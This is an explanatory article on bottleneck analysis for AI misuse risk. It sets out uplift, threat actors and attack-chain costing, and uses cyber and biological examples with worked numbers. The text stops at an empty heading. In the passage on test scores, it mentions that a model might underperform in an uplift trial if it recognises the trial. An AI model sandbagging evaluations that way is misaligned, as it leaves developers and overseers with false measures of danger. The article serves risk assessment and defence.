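# Bottleneck analysis of AI misuse: finding where AI would make serious harm easier

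## What bottleneck reasoning asks

Bottleneck analysis of AI misuse is a method for judging which harmful projects AI would make substantially easier. The analyst takes something a criminal, terrorist group or hostile state might attempt and breaks it into the steps it requires. The analyst then finds the steps that limit whether, how fast or how often the attempt succeeds, and asks whether an AI system would lift those limits. AI developers and governments can use the answers to decide which dangers to test for and which to guard against first.

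Bottleneck reasoning applies to any process with several steps. In a hypothetical bakery, the mixer makes enough dough for 60 loaves an hour, but the only oven bakes 40. If the owner buys a mixer that works twice as fast, she still sells 40 loaves an hour and has more dough waiting. If she buys a second oven instead, output rises to 60, and mixing becomes the slow step. A rival with three ovens and one apprentice kneading by hand would gain far more from the fast mixer.

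Help with a step that was not the bottleneck changes little. The fast mixer could free an hour of the baker's day or spoil fewer batches, but nobody could predict from its specifications how much bread the baker will make next month without also knowing about the oven. Likewise, nobody can judge how dangerous an AI model is from its skill at one step of a harmful project without knowing about the other steps.

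### Four questions

Applied to misuse, the method comes down to four questions:

1. Who is trying to do what?
2. Which step stops them or holds them back?
3. Would AI remove that limit?
4. How much harm would follow?

The order of the questions matters because the analyst has to identify the actor before the limiting step. A step that defeats a lone amateur may be routine for a state laboratory. Asking about harm keeps the analyst from working on limits whose removal would hardly matter. For example, AI might remove the only obstacle to a project that would hurt very few people, while making one that would hurt a great many only slightly easier.

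The nearest official statement of the method is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It advises developers to draw up "threat profiles" before they train a model. Each profile names the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the relevance of the model's abilities to each task, and the harm itself. Bottleneck reasoning focuses instead on the task that stops people, because a model could be relevant to nine tasks out of ten and still not advance the project if people are stuck on the tenth. The draft comes close to this point elsewhere when it notes that often only some of the tasks in a chain benefit from a model, and that existing barriers, such as controls on physical materials, may affect the real risk more than the model does.

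Every analysis of this kind uses five terms. A *threat actor* is the person, group or state that would carry out the harmful project, with given skills, money and access. A *pathway* is one sequence of steps that leads from intent to harm, and most projects have several. A *bottleneck* is a step that limits whether, how fast or how often the project succeeds. The limit may be knowledge, practised skill, materials, money or something else. The *baseline* is what the actor could achieve without the AI system, using every other tool available. *Uplift* is the improvement over that baseline in chance of success, speed, cost or scale.

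The word "bottleneck" is used in different ways. The Google DeepMind study *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed cyberattacks for bottlenecks, defines one as a stage that presents significant hurdles to the attacker and so gives the defender a better chance to disrupt the attack. In practice, the hard step and the limiting step are often the same. They differ when the actor already has somebody who can do the hard step, in which case AI help with it adds little.

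"Uplift" is used even less consistently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, use it for any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI, while the UK's AI safety institute ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI seldom used the word and, when it did, meant the change in performance from one model version to the next. That is a different quantity, because a new model can beat its predecessor on every test without giving people any more help with the step that was stopping them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) sensibly proposes that the definition of uplift in a given study should follow from an explicit risk model, which is a prior account of who might cause harm and how.

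Uplift also comes in at least two forms that call for different responses. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish "capability uplift", which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale. The bakery's second oven was throughput uplift, while a first oven for someone who had none would have been capability uplift.

### Three comparisons in one phrase

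The claim that AI would "differentially enable" a harmful project is a comparison, but the phrase does not specify the baseline. The baseline might be what the actor could do without AI, how much AI helps other harmful projects, or how much it helps the people defending against this one.

Company safety policies usually take account of the options an actor already has. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer should apply stronger safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines it by how far access to the model would increase an actor's power to do severe harm "relative to existing tools". Amazon's thresholds, reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), require "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)".

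The choice of baseline can change the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 novices in 100 can finish some abstract task with a search engine, 25 can finish it with an AI model that has been on sale for a year, and 28 can finish it with a new model. The new model adds 18 percentage points over the search engine and 3 over its predecessor. A developer deciding whether to release the new model would look at the 3-point increase, and NIST does count existing models among the alternatives that a risk assessment should take into account. But five successive releases could each add 3 points without any of them looking like the cause of a 15-point rise, so measuring how AI as a whole has changed the danger requires the older baseline.

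Comparing one harmful project with others helps in deciding where to look first, because specialists, laboratory time and safeguards are all scarce and a capable general-purpose model will probably help a little with almost anything. Carter Musheno describes how fields differ in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A cyber operation can take place entirely online, where AI models can act directly. Political influence needs an audience, and a weapons programme needs materials and facilities, which a model cannot supply. A modest gain over the baseline in one field may therefore deserve attention before a larger gain in another, if it eases the step that was holding people back.

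Bottleneck reasoning also compares how much AI helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, points out that the ability to find a weakness in software helps both the attacker who wants to exploit it and the defender who wants to repair it first. Equal access does not necessarily mean equal benefit, because defenders have bottlenecks of their own. CSIS reports that the AI systems in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. If repair is the defenders' slow step, faster discovery will help them little, much as the fast mixer did little for the bakery.

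A project can pass one of these comparisons and fail another. For example, AI might help attackers far beyond their baseline, and more than it helps any other kind of wrongdoer, but help defenders even more. Two people who disagree about whether AI "enables" some harm may agree on the facts and be making different comparisons.

### Where the idea comes from

The central claim comes from manufacturing. Eliyahu Goldratt, a physicist who turned to management, popularised what he called the theory of constraints in his 1984 novel *The Goal*. A factory's output depends on its tightest constraint, so managers should find that constraint, improve it before spending money elsewhere, and then look again, because a different constraint will now be limiting output.

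The steps can be drawn as a fault tree, a safety engineering method that engineers at Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s while working on the US Minuteman missile. They started with a failure and traced it back through the events that could produce it, marking where several events had to occur together and where any one of them would be enough. The same distinction applies to misuse. If every step in a pathway is necessary, blocking one of them blocks the pathway, although an actor who has other pathways may switch to one of those.

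Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, notes that quantitative risk assessment developed around engineered systems and that experts have argued at length over whether it suits terrorism. One reason for doubt is that attackers choose their route and can change it, unlike a valve that fails by chance. Another is that terrorist attacks are rare, so analysts have few cases on which to base estimates. Righetti concludes that numbers are still useful because they expose the premises on which experts differ, provided that qualitative evidence about actors and barriers accompanies them.

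In computer security, the US defence company Lockheed Martin described a typical cyberattack as seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. This attack chain gave defenders a shared vocabulary and, more usefully, a list of points where they could interrupt an attack. In biosecurity, *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) modelled a biological attack as a chain of steps to compare the danger from many weak actors with that from a few powerful ones.

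AI companies have since adopted this language. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to identify the steps that most obstruct malicious actors and to concentrate their safety resources on those steps. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "High" threshold for cyber risk if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

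### Why test scores were not enough

Developers needed this sort of reasoning because their tests kept producing alarming scores that were hard to interpret. On a virology test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, leading models score about 52 percent and human experts about 22 percent, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). These scores show that models have knowledge experts often lack, but not that a lack of knowledge was what kept any particular person from obtaining a weapon.

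Experiments with people give reason to distinguish AI's help with written instructions from its help with physical laboratory work. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. In another, 153 participants did the physical laboratory work, and AI access had no significant effect on whether they completed a multistage task. The tasks and participants differed, so the studies don't cleanly compare one step with another, but the results are what one would expect if written instructions were not the main obstacle for novices. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compares earlier trials that show a similar pattern. They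 include a computer-based study of 57 novices whose accuracy rose 4.16-fold with AI, and laboratory studies with small or inconclusive effects.

The 153-person trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones may do better. Its participants were also novices. Better planning might be much more useful to a trained scientist who already has the manual skill.

Cyber tests raise a similar difficulty. Rodriguez and colleagues observe that a high score on an exercise in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions) is not enough for a company to decide which defences to buy. The company would also need to know whether reverse engineering required a lot of resources in the attacks it faces.

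Scores can also make a model look safer than it is. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that older hacking benchmarks, built around isolated and predictable tasks, no longer capture how the most capable models behave in realistic settings. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* raises the possibility that a model will underperform in an uplift trial if it recognises the trial. So a developer cannot discount every worrying result by assuming that the real world is harder than the test.

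Musheno's guide for CSIS illustrates what the scores leave out with a gate above the ground and a ladder leading up to it. The gate is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. Its height represents only difficulty, so the harm behind a high gate may be less serious than the harm behind a low one. The rungs are what the actor needs to reach the gate: expertise, money, equipment, materials, personnel and access. Nearly every actor already has some rungs, and AI can add others by supplying information, writing code or helping to work out why something failed.

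Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a gate stands ten rungs up a ladder. An amateur has the lowest two rungs, and a well-equipped organisation has all but the seventh. If an AI model supplies the sixth, seventh and eighth, the organisation can climb to the gate, but the amateur has only five rungs and still faces a wide gap above the second. The model would get the same score on any benchmark whoever uses it, because a benchmark measures the rungs that AI can supply. The danger depends just as much on which rungs the user already has and which are still missing.

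The image is less good at showing speed. A criminal group that already succeeds once a month, and with AI succeeds every day, has crossed no new threshold of feasibility, but it does more harm. Musheno's written definition handles this better, because it counts a capability as significantly dangerous when it lets more people achieve the harm, or when it substantially increases the speed, scale, reliability or concealment with which they can do so. A single ladder also implies a single route to the harm. Most harmful projects have several, and the analyst has to set out the steps of each before deciding which are missing.

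## Breaking a harmful project into steps and finding the limiting one

The steps of a cyberattack depend on who is attacking, what they are attacking and what result they want, so the analyst specifies those three things before listing the steps.

AI companies tend to start from the harmful outcome. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises developers to begin with the most severe outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and to identify them by studying past disasters and talking to specialists. Developers then write a scenario, much like one of NIST's threat profiles, and record their assumptions about the attacker's tools, skills and money. This record lets someone notice later if a conclusion about "hackers" applies only to hobbyists.

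A step can be a bottleneck for one harmful outcome and unnecessary for another. *Attack Chain Analyses*, a set of forecasts by the US research organisation Golden Gate Institute for AI, covers targeted phishing, in which an attacker deceives a chosen person by email. The institute's list of current bottlenecks includes moving from the first computer to others and gaining wider access rights. An attacker has to take both steps to get data from across a company, but not to trick one employee into transferring money.

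*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the research non-profit SaferAI, 2025) describes each scenario by its actor, its target and its vector, or type of attack. For cyberattacks, the researchers combine five levels of attacker, a government list of critical sectors and the seven types of attack in Google DeepMind's study. The attacker levels come from a RAND scale that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. This gives 560 combinations, which is far too many to model, and some make little sense, since hobbyists rarely go after well-guarded military systems. The researchers keep combinations that have happened before or are plausible, and add a few novel ones because AI might make unprecedented attacks possible.

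### One project, several actors

A novice may fail at the first step that requires practised skill. An expert criminal group gets past that step easily, but then runs short of suitable victims or workers, or worries about the police. A state has the people and money but may still hold back because it knows too little about the target or fears retaliation.

An expert panelist who contributed to the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* says that states already attack infrastructure at little cost without AI, and that they are generally limited by a lack of intelligence about the target. A ransomware group, which locks up victims' data and demands payment, is more likely to lack technical ability.

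Tests of AI models show the same dependence on the user. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes outside evaluators' tests of the model on chemical and biological scenarios. They found that it might save time for technically trained users, but that it gave less trained users minimal help and sometimes set them back, a difference that averaging the two groups would have hidden.

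The Frontier Model Forum reports that most of its members' thresholds for cyber risk concern help for people with little expertise, and that they generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced attackers. It says skilled attackers may be less of a concern because they may gain less from the tools at first and may be more attentive to international norms, but it concedes that they may also be capable of the greatest harm. Its members have not settled how to compare a small gain for thousands of novices with a large gain for one capable group, which is partly a question about which bottleneck matters more.

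### Rules for splitting the steps

Having chosen a scenario, Murray and colleagues work backwards from the harm, much as engineers do with a fault tree. They separate how often people try, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does. They then divide the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes in a year, because AI might draw in new attackers, speed up existing ones, or both. They split the chance of success most finely, since it usually hides the most detail. Five rules govern the splitting:

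- Keep going until an expert could estimate each step and the steps show every way in which AI might help.
- Avoid forks, where the result of one step decides which steps come next.
- Leave out anything the attacker could succeed without.
- Leave out a step that would fail for the same reason as an earlier one.
- Stop when choosing the sub-steps would introduce more error than an overall estimate. This usually happens when records show how often a step succeeds but not how.

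The rule about shared reasons for failure prevents double counting. Suppose half of all groups attempting a project lack the money for it. An analyst who lists two steps that both depend on that money, and gives each a 50 percent chance of success, will conclude that only a quarter of groups can complete both. The true figure is half, because any group that can pay for one step can pay for the other.

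Two of the rules have drawbacks. An analyst who avoids forks has to draw a separate pathway for each route, and none of those pathways will show an attacker who switches routes partway through. Leaving out inessential steps works well for judging whether a project can succeed at all, but an optional step may still save a great deal of time. If AI makes that step easy, attacks could become more frequent even if no necessary step has changed.

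Dividing a project into finer steps makes each one easier to estimate and shows more clearly which one a safeguard should protect. Finer steps also match the available tests better, because a typical benchmark measures one narrow skill. But when an expert estimates how often a capable state gains entry to a network, she draws on everything she knows about the many ways in. If the analyst replaces that estimate with five sub-steps, the model omits any way in that the sub-steps don't describe. Experts may also picture different attacks as they estimate different sub-steps, so that the combined estimate describes no attack that could happen. Each extra step adds to the cost of consulting them.

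It makes sense to split a step only where the pieces would need different evidence or different safeguards. A broad step can stay whole if there are good records of it.

### Estimating what each step costs

After listing the steps, the analyst can look for the ones that take the most time and expertise. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their study on this idea. They argue that some stages of a sophisticated attack have needed so much of both that only well-resourced attackers could attempt them, and that the main danger from AI is that it could drastically reduce these requirements. They compare their task to measuring inflation. Statisticians price a fixed basket of goods year after year, and the researchers want to price a basket of attacks as AI models improve.

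To choose the basket, they examined more than 12,000 observed attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of other incidents. They settled on seven types of attack:

- phishing;
- malware, or malicious software;
- denial of service, which floods a system until it stops working;
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications;
- SQL injection, which abuses a website's database;
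- zero-day attacks, which use flaws unknown to defenders;
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages.

The selection favoured attack types that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI. The 12,000 attempts show where attackers wanted AI's help, but not necessarily where they were stuck, because people use AI for plenty of tasks they could do themselves.

The researchers drew up a first list of bottlenecks using real attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, had reconstructed. To check the list, they asked ten offensive security experts from Google to estimate the cost of thirteen historical attacks. All thirteen had succeeded and had caused, or could have caused, exceptional harm. They included Stuxnet, the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and the Equifax data breach.

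Each expert took two cases and estimated, phase by phase, the days of work and direct spending needed to repeat the attack. All of them assumed the same attacker, a cyber expert of median skill at Google, working without AI. For each of seven cases, two experts made independent estimates and could revise them after seeing each other's reasoning. For each of the other six, one expert made the estimates and a second commented. The researchers converted days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10 percent of an attack's total resources.

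| Phase | Cases where it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.60% (11.00% without SolarWinds) | $525,000 ($16,500 without SolarWinds) |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 |
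| Installation | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 |

Weaponization (preparing the means of attack) is a much bigger bottleneck than reconnaissance (researching the target). In the major data breaches, the bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the steps.

The average shares almost certainly cover all thirteen cases, although Rodriguez and colleagues describe those for weaponization and reconnaissance as averages over only the cases where those phases were bottlenecks. A phase has to reach 10 percent to count as a bottleneck, so an average over only such cases could not be below 10 percent, but four of the seven averages are. The seven also add up to 100.46 percent, close to the 100 percent that averages over all thirteen cases should give. The small discrepancy may come from rounding.

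If so, the printed figure understates how dominant weaponization was in the cases where it was a bottleneck. It took less than 10 percent of the total in each of the four cases where it was not a bottleneck, so it must have averaged between 47 and 52 percent in the other nine.

SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign that reached its victims through a widely used software product, distorts the figures for actions on objectives, the phase in which attackers do what they broke in to do. Removing it from the thirteen cases lowers the phase's average share of resources from 17.60 to 11.00 percent, so the phase must have taken about 97 percent of the resources in SolarWinds. The effect on the dollar averages is even larger. Actions on objectives costs far more than weaponization only when SolarWinds is included, and its average cost falls to $16,500 without that case.

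The 10 percent threshold is also low. If seven phases took equal shares of the total, each would take about 14 percent and count as a bottleneck. The survey's counts add up to 34 bottlenecks, or between two and three per attack. The result also depends on how the analyst divides the attack into phases. A phase that takes 16 percent of the total is a bottleneck, but if the analyst splits it in half, neither half is.

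A more serious limitation is that every case assumes the same imagined attacker, a median Google expert. This makes the thirteen cases comparable, but it removes the differences between actors that decide where a real group gets stuck. Even a difference in wages can change which step costs the most. In an invented example, one step takes 40 days of work and another needs a $20,000 purchase. At $2,000 a day, roughly what a $500,000 salary implies, labour makes up 80 percent of the total cost. For a group that pays its people $200 a day, labour makes up 29 percent and the purchase 71 percent.

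### Testing a model on the expensive steps

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested an AI model on skills that the bottlenecks required. They used 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, an evaluation company, in which the model had to find a hidden piece of text in a practice system. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model of the time, solved 11: both trivial challenges, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. The researchers judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. It made small syntax errors and often tried minor variations on an idea that had already failed.

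The model did best at staying hidden, with a 40 percent success rate. The researchers place that skill mainly in installation and in command and control, which together took less than 10 percent of the resources in their survey. Judged by resources alone, the skill was therefore not worth much to an attacker. The model's 30 percent success rate in developing malware was more relevant, because that work belongs largely to weaponization. It scored about 11 percent on reconnaissance and 6 percent on exploiting vulnerabilities.

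Those scores are now out of date. Google DeepMind reported that by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro could solve 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. The later test allowed up to 200 attempts at a challenge and counted a single success, but this change in procedure is unlikely to explain a rise from 1 to 11. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of a new set of 13 challenges, each of which simulated a whole attack from beginning to end. It could do most of the hard steps separately but could not combine them, so the limiting step for a model working alone was combining the steps, which no list of phases includes.

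Google's later models are stronger. In October 2026, the commentator Zvi noted in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's safety assessment could not rule out that its new model had reached various danger thresholds.

Google DeepMind still uses the costing method, though the earlier scores are out of date. For Gemini 3 Pro, specialists again estimated the cost of each phase of major historical attacks, and the company added an estimate of how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate.

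### Asking why there are not twice as many attacks

The Golden Gate Institute for AI starts from how often attacks happen, which a list of costs doesn't explain. If attackers carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind each week, something must be keeping them from carrying out 2,000, and the analyst's job is to find out what.

One of the institute's two kinds of answer is diminishing returns, where each further attempt yields less as attackers do more of something. They might run out of easily compromised computers, or of companies vulnerable to a particular method. The institute calls a step rate-limiting when its returns fall steeply. A member of its expert panel describes this pattern in ransomware. When a new weakness that is easy to exploit appears, criminals rush to use it, and the spike in attacks ends within a couple of weeks because they run out of vulnerable victims. Faster attack software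 would have ended the spike sooner without adding many victims.

The other answer is a thermostatic effect, in which a rise in attacks provokes a response that brings them back down. Victims train their staff, software companies put more effort into security, and police forces investigate. Attackers anticipate some of this. A ransomware gang once apologised after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital. Attackers who hold a zero-day use it sparingly, because defenders can fix the flaw once they notice it.

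From this reasoning the institute derives three conditions. An advance in AI will significantly increase the rate of attacks if:

1. it helps with every rate-limiting step;
2. no important thermostatic effect is in play;
3. it doesn't help defenders to the same degree.

The institute applies them to denial-of-service attacks, for example. In these attacks, the attacker floods a website or network with traffic from hijacked computers. Some attacks send generic traffic to overwhelm the network connection. Others imitate real users, which makes them harder to block, but they have to be tailored to each target.

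| Step | Does it hold attacks down? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up infrastructure | No | – |
| Taking over other computers | Depends | Easily compromised machines may run out |
| Command and control | No | – |
| Choosing targets | Only for attacks on many small victims | Gathering details about each victim takes work |
| Preparing the attack | Only for attacks that imitate users | Each target needs its own version |
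| Getting paid | Depends | Some ways of collecting money are easy, others not |

The institute also lists two effects outside the chain that counteract harm as it grows. Prosecution would intensify only if things got much worse, while security companies improve their defences gradually as attacks do damage.

Its forecast follows from the table. Attacks that imitate users are likely to increase as AI agents learn to do the tailoring, because the labour of tailoring now limits these attacks. Generic floods may grow only marginally, because they are limited by the supply of easily compromised computers and of profitable victims without protection, and AI does little to increase either. An analyst who scored AI's help with "denial of service" as a whole would miss this difference.

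The forecast is only as reliable as the judgements in the table. The institute gives no measurements for them, and two of the six rows read "depends". The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *AI and Cybersecurity* describes the project as an early, partial draft, although experienced security specialists contributed to it.

The conditions are a little too strict because returns usually diminish gradually. An attacker who gets help with only one of two rate-limiting steps may still carry out somewhat more attacks. The institute acknowledges that an advance will generally have some effect, small or large.

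Thermostatic effects can also arrive late. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines organisations that have spent very little on security because they assumed attackers would not bother with them. More attacks may lead them to spend more, but probably not in time to prevent the first losses. If the response takes two years, an analyst who records only that a thermostatic effect exists will miss the harm done in the meantime.

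AI might let attackers bypass the thermostat altogether. If their attacks succeed more often, they need fewer attempts and attract less attention for the same gain. New attackers may also care less about retaliation than established ones. The institute mentions small states that can't match today's criminal gangs but could with AI.

The approach assumes that attackers would carry out more attacks if they could. This assumption is reasonable for criminals who want money, less so for a state that wants one particular secret, and barely so for a group planning a single act of mass violence. For such a group, it is more useful to ask why earlier attempts failed.

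### Learning from projects that failed

A past failure is direct evidence that someone with a real motive got stuck. It can reveal obstacles that an estimate of the resources needed would leave out, such as quarrels within the group or an informer. Murray and colleagues use historical cases, incident reports and base rates (how often something has happened before) to estimate risk without AI. To check their estimates, they gave one cybersecurity expert twelve of them, including three they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging for cyberattacks, where specialists have thousands of incidents to learn from, but it comes from only one expert.

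Other fields have far fewer cases. Google DeepMind calls its own estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios highly uncertain because so little historical data exists. Murray and colleagues note that the absence of biological attacks in recent years does put an upper limit on how common they can be. The limit is loose. Suppose, as an invented example, that some kind of attack has not occurred for 30 years. If it happened once a decade on average, a 30-year gap would still come up about 5 percent of the time, so the gap alone can't exclude a rate slightly lower than that. We also can't tell from it which step, if any, has been stopping people.

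Even with a fair number of failures, counting them at each step can mislead, because fewer groups reach the later steps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that twenty attempts at an abstract project failed, twelve at step 2, five at step 4 and three at step 7. Step 2 has the most failures, but all twenty groups reached it, so its failure rate is 60 percent. Eight groups reached step 4 and five failed there, a rate of 63 percent. Only three reached step 7, and all of them failed, which makes it the hardest step by failure rate.

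Now suppose that seven other groups succeeded and kept it secret. Then ten groups reached step 7, and only 30 percent failed there. The failure rate drops to 33 percent at step 4 and 44 percent at step 2. Including these seven groups, which the analyst doesn't know about, reverses the order of difficulty and makes step 2 the hardest.

Some successes may well have stayed secret. Spies have good reason to conceal an operation that worked, and the Golden Gate Institute for AI quotes a panel member who points out that using a cyber technique exposes it and limits its future use. Failures can also go unrecorded, because a group that gives up early, or never starts because the project looks too hard, leaves little to study. The record therefore probably understates whatever obstacle comes first. The record of biological weapons programmes is richer than most, but it consists largely of programmes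 that somebody eventually exposed.

Historical cases also become outdated, because an obstacle that defeated a group thirty years ago may have since disappeared without any help from AI. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore excluded attacks from before 2010, so that their cases would reflect modern defences. They also asked their experts for the least that a sophisticated attacker might need at each phase, so as not to treat the original attackers' mistakes as unavoidable.

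### When the methods disagree

Cost estimates show where attackers' effort goes, questions about frequency show what limits the number of attacks, and past failures show what has stopped people outright. These methods sometimes lead to the same conclusion. For example, command and control was a bottleneck in only three of the thirteen attacks whose costs Google's experts estimated, and the Golden Gate Institute for AI does not count it as one in either phishing or denial of service. Both results rest on the judgement of security professionals, so they are not fully independent, but an evaluator with a limited budget could reasonably examine other steps first.

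The seven-stage attack chain ends when the attacker achieves his aim inside the victim's system. It doesn't cover getting paid, so a survey confined to those stages can't reveal a bottleneck in money laundering, however serious it is. The institute makes this criticism of *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025), Google DeepMind's summary of the study. It also objects that the work leaves out how attackers and defenders adjust to each other, but it acknowledges that Google DeepMind's analysis is far more detailed than its own and has much more data behind it.

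Staying hidden is harder to classify. Its cost was low in the survey, if installation and command and control are a fair guide, but an attacker who gets caught at this step may lose everything he spent on the earlier ones. Murray and colleagues prefer to look for bottlenecks in the likelihood of success at each step, partly because they think likelihood will work across more fields than cost. Likelihood would certainly handle this case better, since a step that takes one day can still fail nine times in ten. But where records are poor, experts would again have to estimate the likelihoods.

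For common crimes such as phishing, the question about frequency is probably the best place to start, because analysts can track how the number of attacks changes with conditions. Cost estimates suit expensive operations that investigators have reconstructed in detail. For rare attacks with mass casualties, analysts have to rely on past failures and expert judgement, with wide margins for error.

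If two methods point to different limiting steps, the analyst should check that they describe the same actor before deciding that one is wrong. Google's experts estimated what attacks would cost a skilled professional, while a record of failures may cover mostly amateurs, so both methods could be right about the limiting step for the actors they describe.

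## How much removing one bottleneck changes

After finding the limiting step, an analyst still has to work out how much would change if AI removed it. That depends on how the steps combine. Their times add up, their chances of success multiply, and the step with the smallest capacity limits the output of a repeated project.

The invented project below has five abstract steps. C is the bottleneck in every row, but the word means something different in each.

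| | A | B | C | D | E | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed (weeks) | 2 | 4 | 30 | 6 | 8 | 50 |
| Chance of success | 90% | 80% | 10% | 70% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Capacity (per year) | 40 | 25 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 3 |

### Time adds up

If the steps must be done one after another, the project takes 50 weeks. If AI makes C ten times faster, C takes 3 weeks instead of 30, and the project takes 23. If AI instead makes everything except C ten times faster, the other four steps shrink from 20 weeks to 2, but the project still takes 32.

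The general formula comes from computing, where it bears the name of the computer designer Gene Amdahl:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here *f* is the share of the original time that the improved steps took, and *s* is how many times faster those steps are now. For step C, *f* is 30/50, or 0.6, and *s* is 10, so the whole project becomes about 2.2 times faster. If the other four steps become 10 times faster instead, *f* is 0.4 and the project becomes about 1.6 times faster.

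However large *s* becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − f). An AI system that did C instantly would still leave 20 weeks of other work. A second tenfold improvement in C, from 3 weeks to about two days, would save less than three weeks. The formula also works for money if *f* is a share of the cost. Removing some bottlenecks would change little. For example, eliminating a phase that only just met Google DeepMind's 10 percent rule would make the attack only a tenth cheaper.

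The calculation is different when steps overlap. If a second person can do D while the first is busy with C, the project takes 44 weeks, and speeding up D saves no time. If C becomes ten times faster, the project takes 20 weeks, because D is now the longer of the two and determines when E can start.

AI help can also take time to set up. In *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, Walsh (2024) gives an example from ordinary antibody research, where a machine-learning method produced a nearly 29-fold improvement over a traditional one but took more than 12 months to develop. Walsh suggests that a fairer comparison would count the rounds of traditional work the team could have done in that time.

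### Chances multiply

An actor who has to pass every step succeeds with a probability equal to the product of the separate chances:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.0252, or about 2.5 percent

Each number is the chance of passing a step for an actor who has already reached it.

C matters in this model because it has the most room to improve. Doubling any one of the five numbers would double the result, but A already succeeds 90 percent of the time and can't double. Making a step certain multiplies the project's chance by 1/p, where *p* is the step's present chance. If AI made A certain, the project's chance would rise only to 2.8 percent. Making E certain would raise it to 5 percent, and making C certain would raise it to 25 percent.

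The other steps matter more for the chance of success than they did for time. If AI made A, B, D and E certain and gave no help with C, the project's chance would still rise fourfold, to 10 percent. An evaluator who tested the model only on C would miss this increase. But if the actor cannot pass a step at all, the product of the chances is zero, and help with other steps is useless until that changes.

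### The smallest capacity sets the output

A criminal group that repeats its project all year is more like the bakery. Its output is limited to the smallest of its five capacities, min(40, 25, 3, 12, 8) = 3 a year, so help with A, B, D or E doesn't increase it.

If AI removes the limit at C, output rises from 3 to 8, where E becomes the bottleneck. An AI system that raised C's capacity to 800 would therefore help the group no more than one that raised it to 8. Removing E's limit as well would raise output to 12, the limit at D. Removing D's limit next would raise it to 25, the limit at B, and removing B's would raise it to 40, the limit at A.

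Once one model has raised C's capacity above 8, a better score on C by the next model no longer indicates that the group can produce more, so the developer needs to test E instead.

The table below compares removing the limit at step C with removing the limits at all the other steps. For time, removing a limit makes the step instantaneous.

| | Now | C no longer limits | A, B, D and E no longer limit |
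|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 50 weeks | 20 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Chance of success | 2.5% | 25% | 10% |
| Output per year | 3 | 8 | 3 |

Only the bottom row justifies ignoring every step except the bottleneck. In the other two rows, C is the single step that matters most, but a model that helped with the other steps could still make a large difference. Before an analyst dismisses AI's help with a step as irrelevant, she should therefore say which row she is using. Chance of success is usually the right measure for a group planning one attack. Output suits professional attackers, and time matters most to an actor who has a deadline or risks discovery every week.

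### A slow step and an unreliable one

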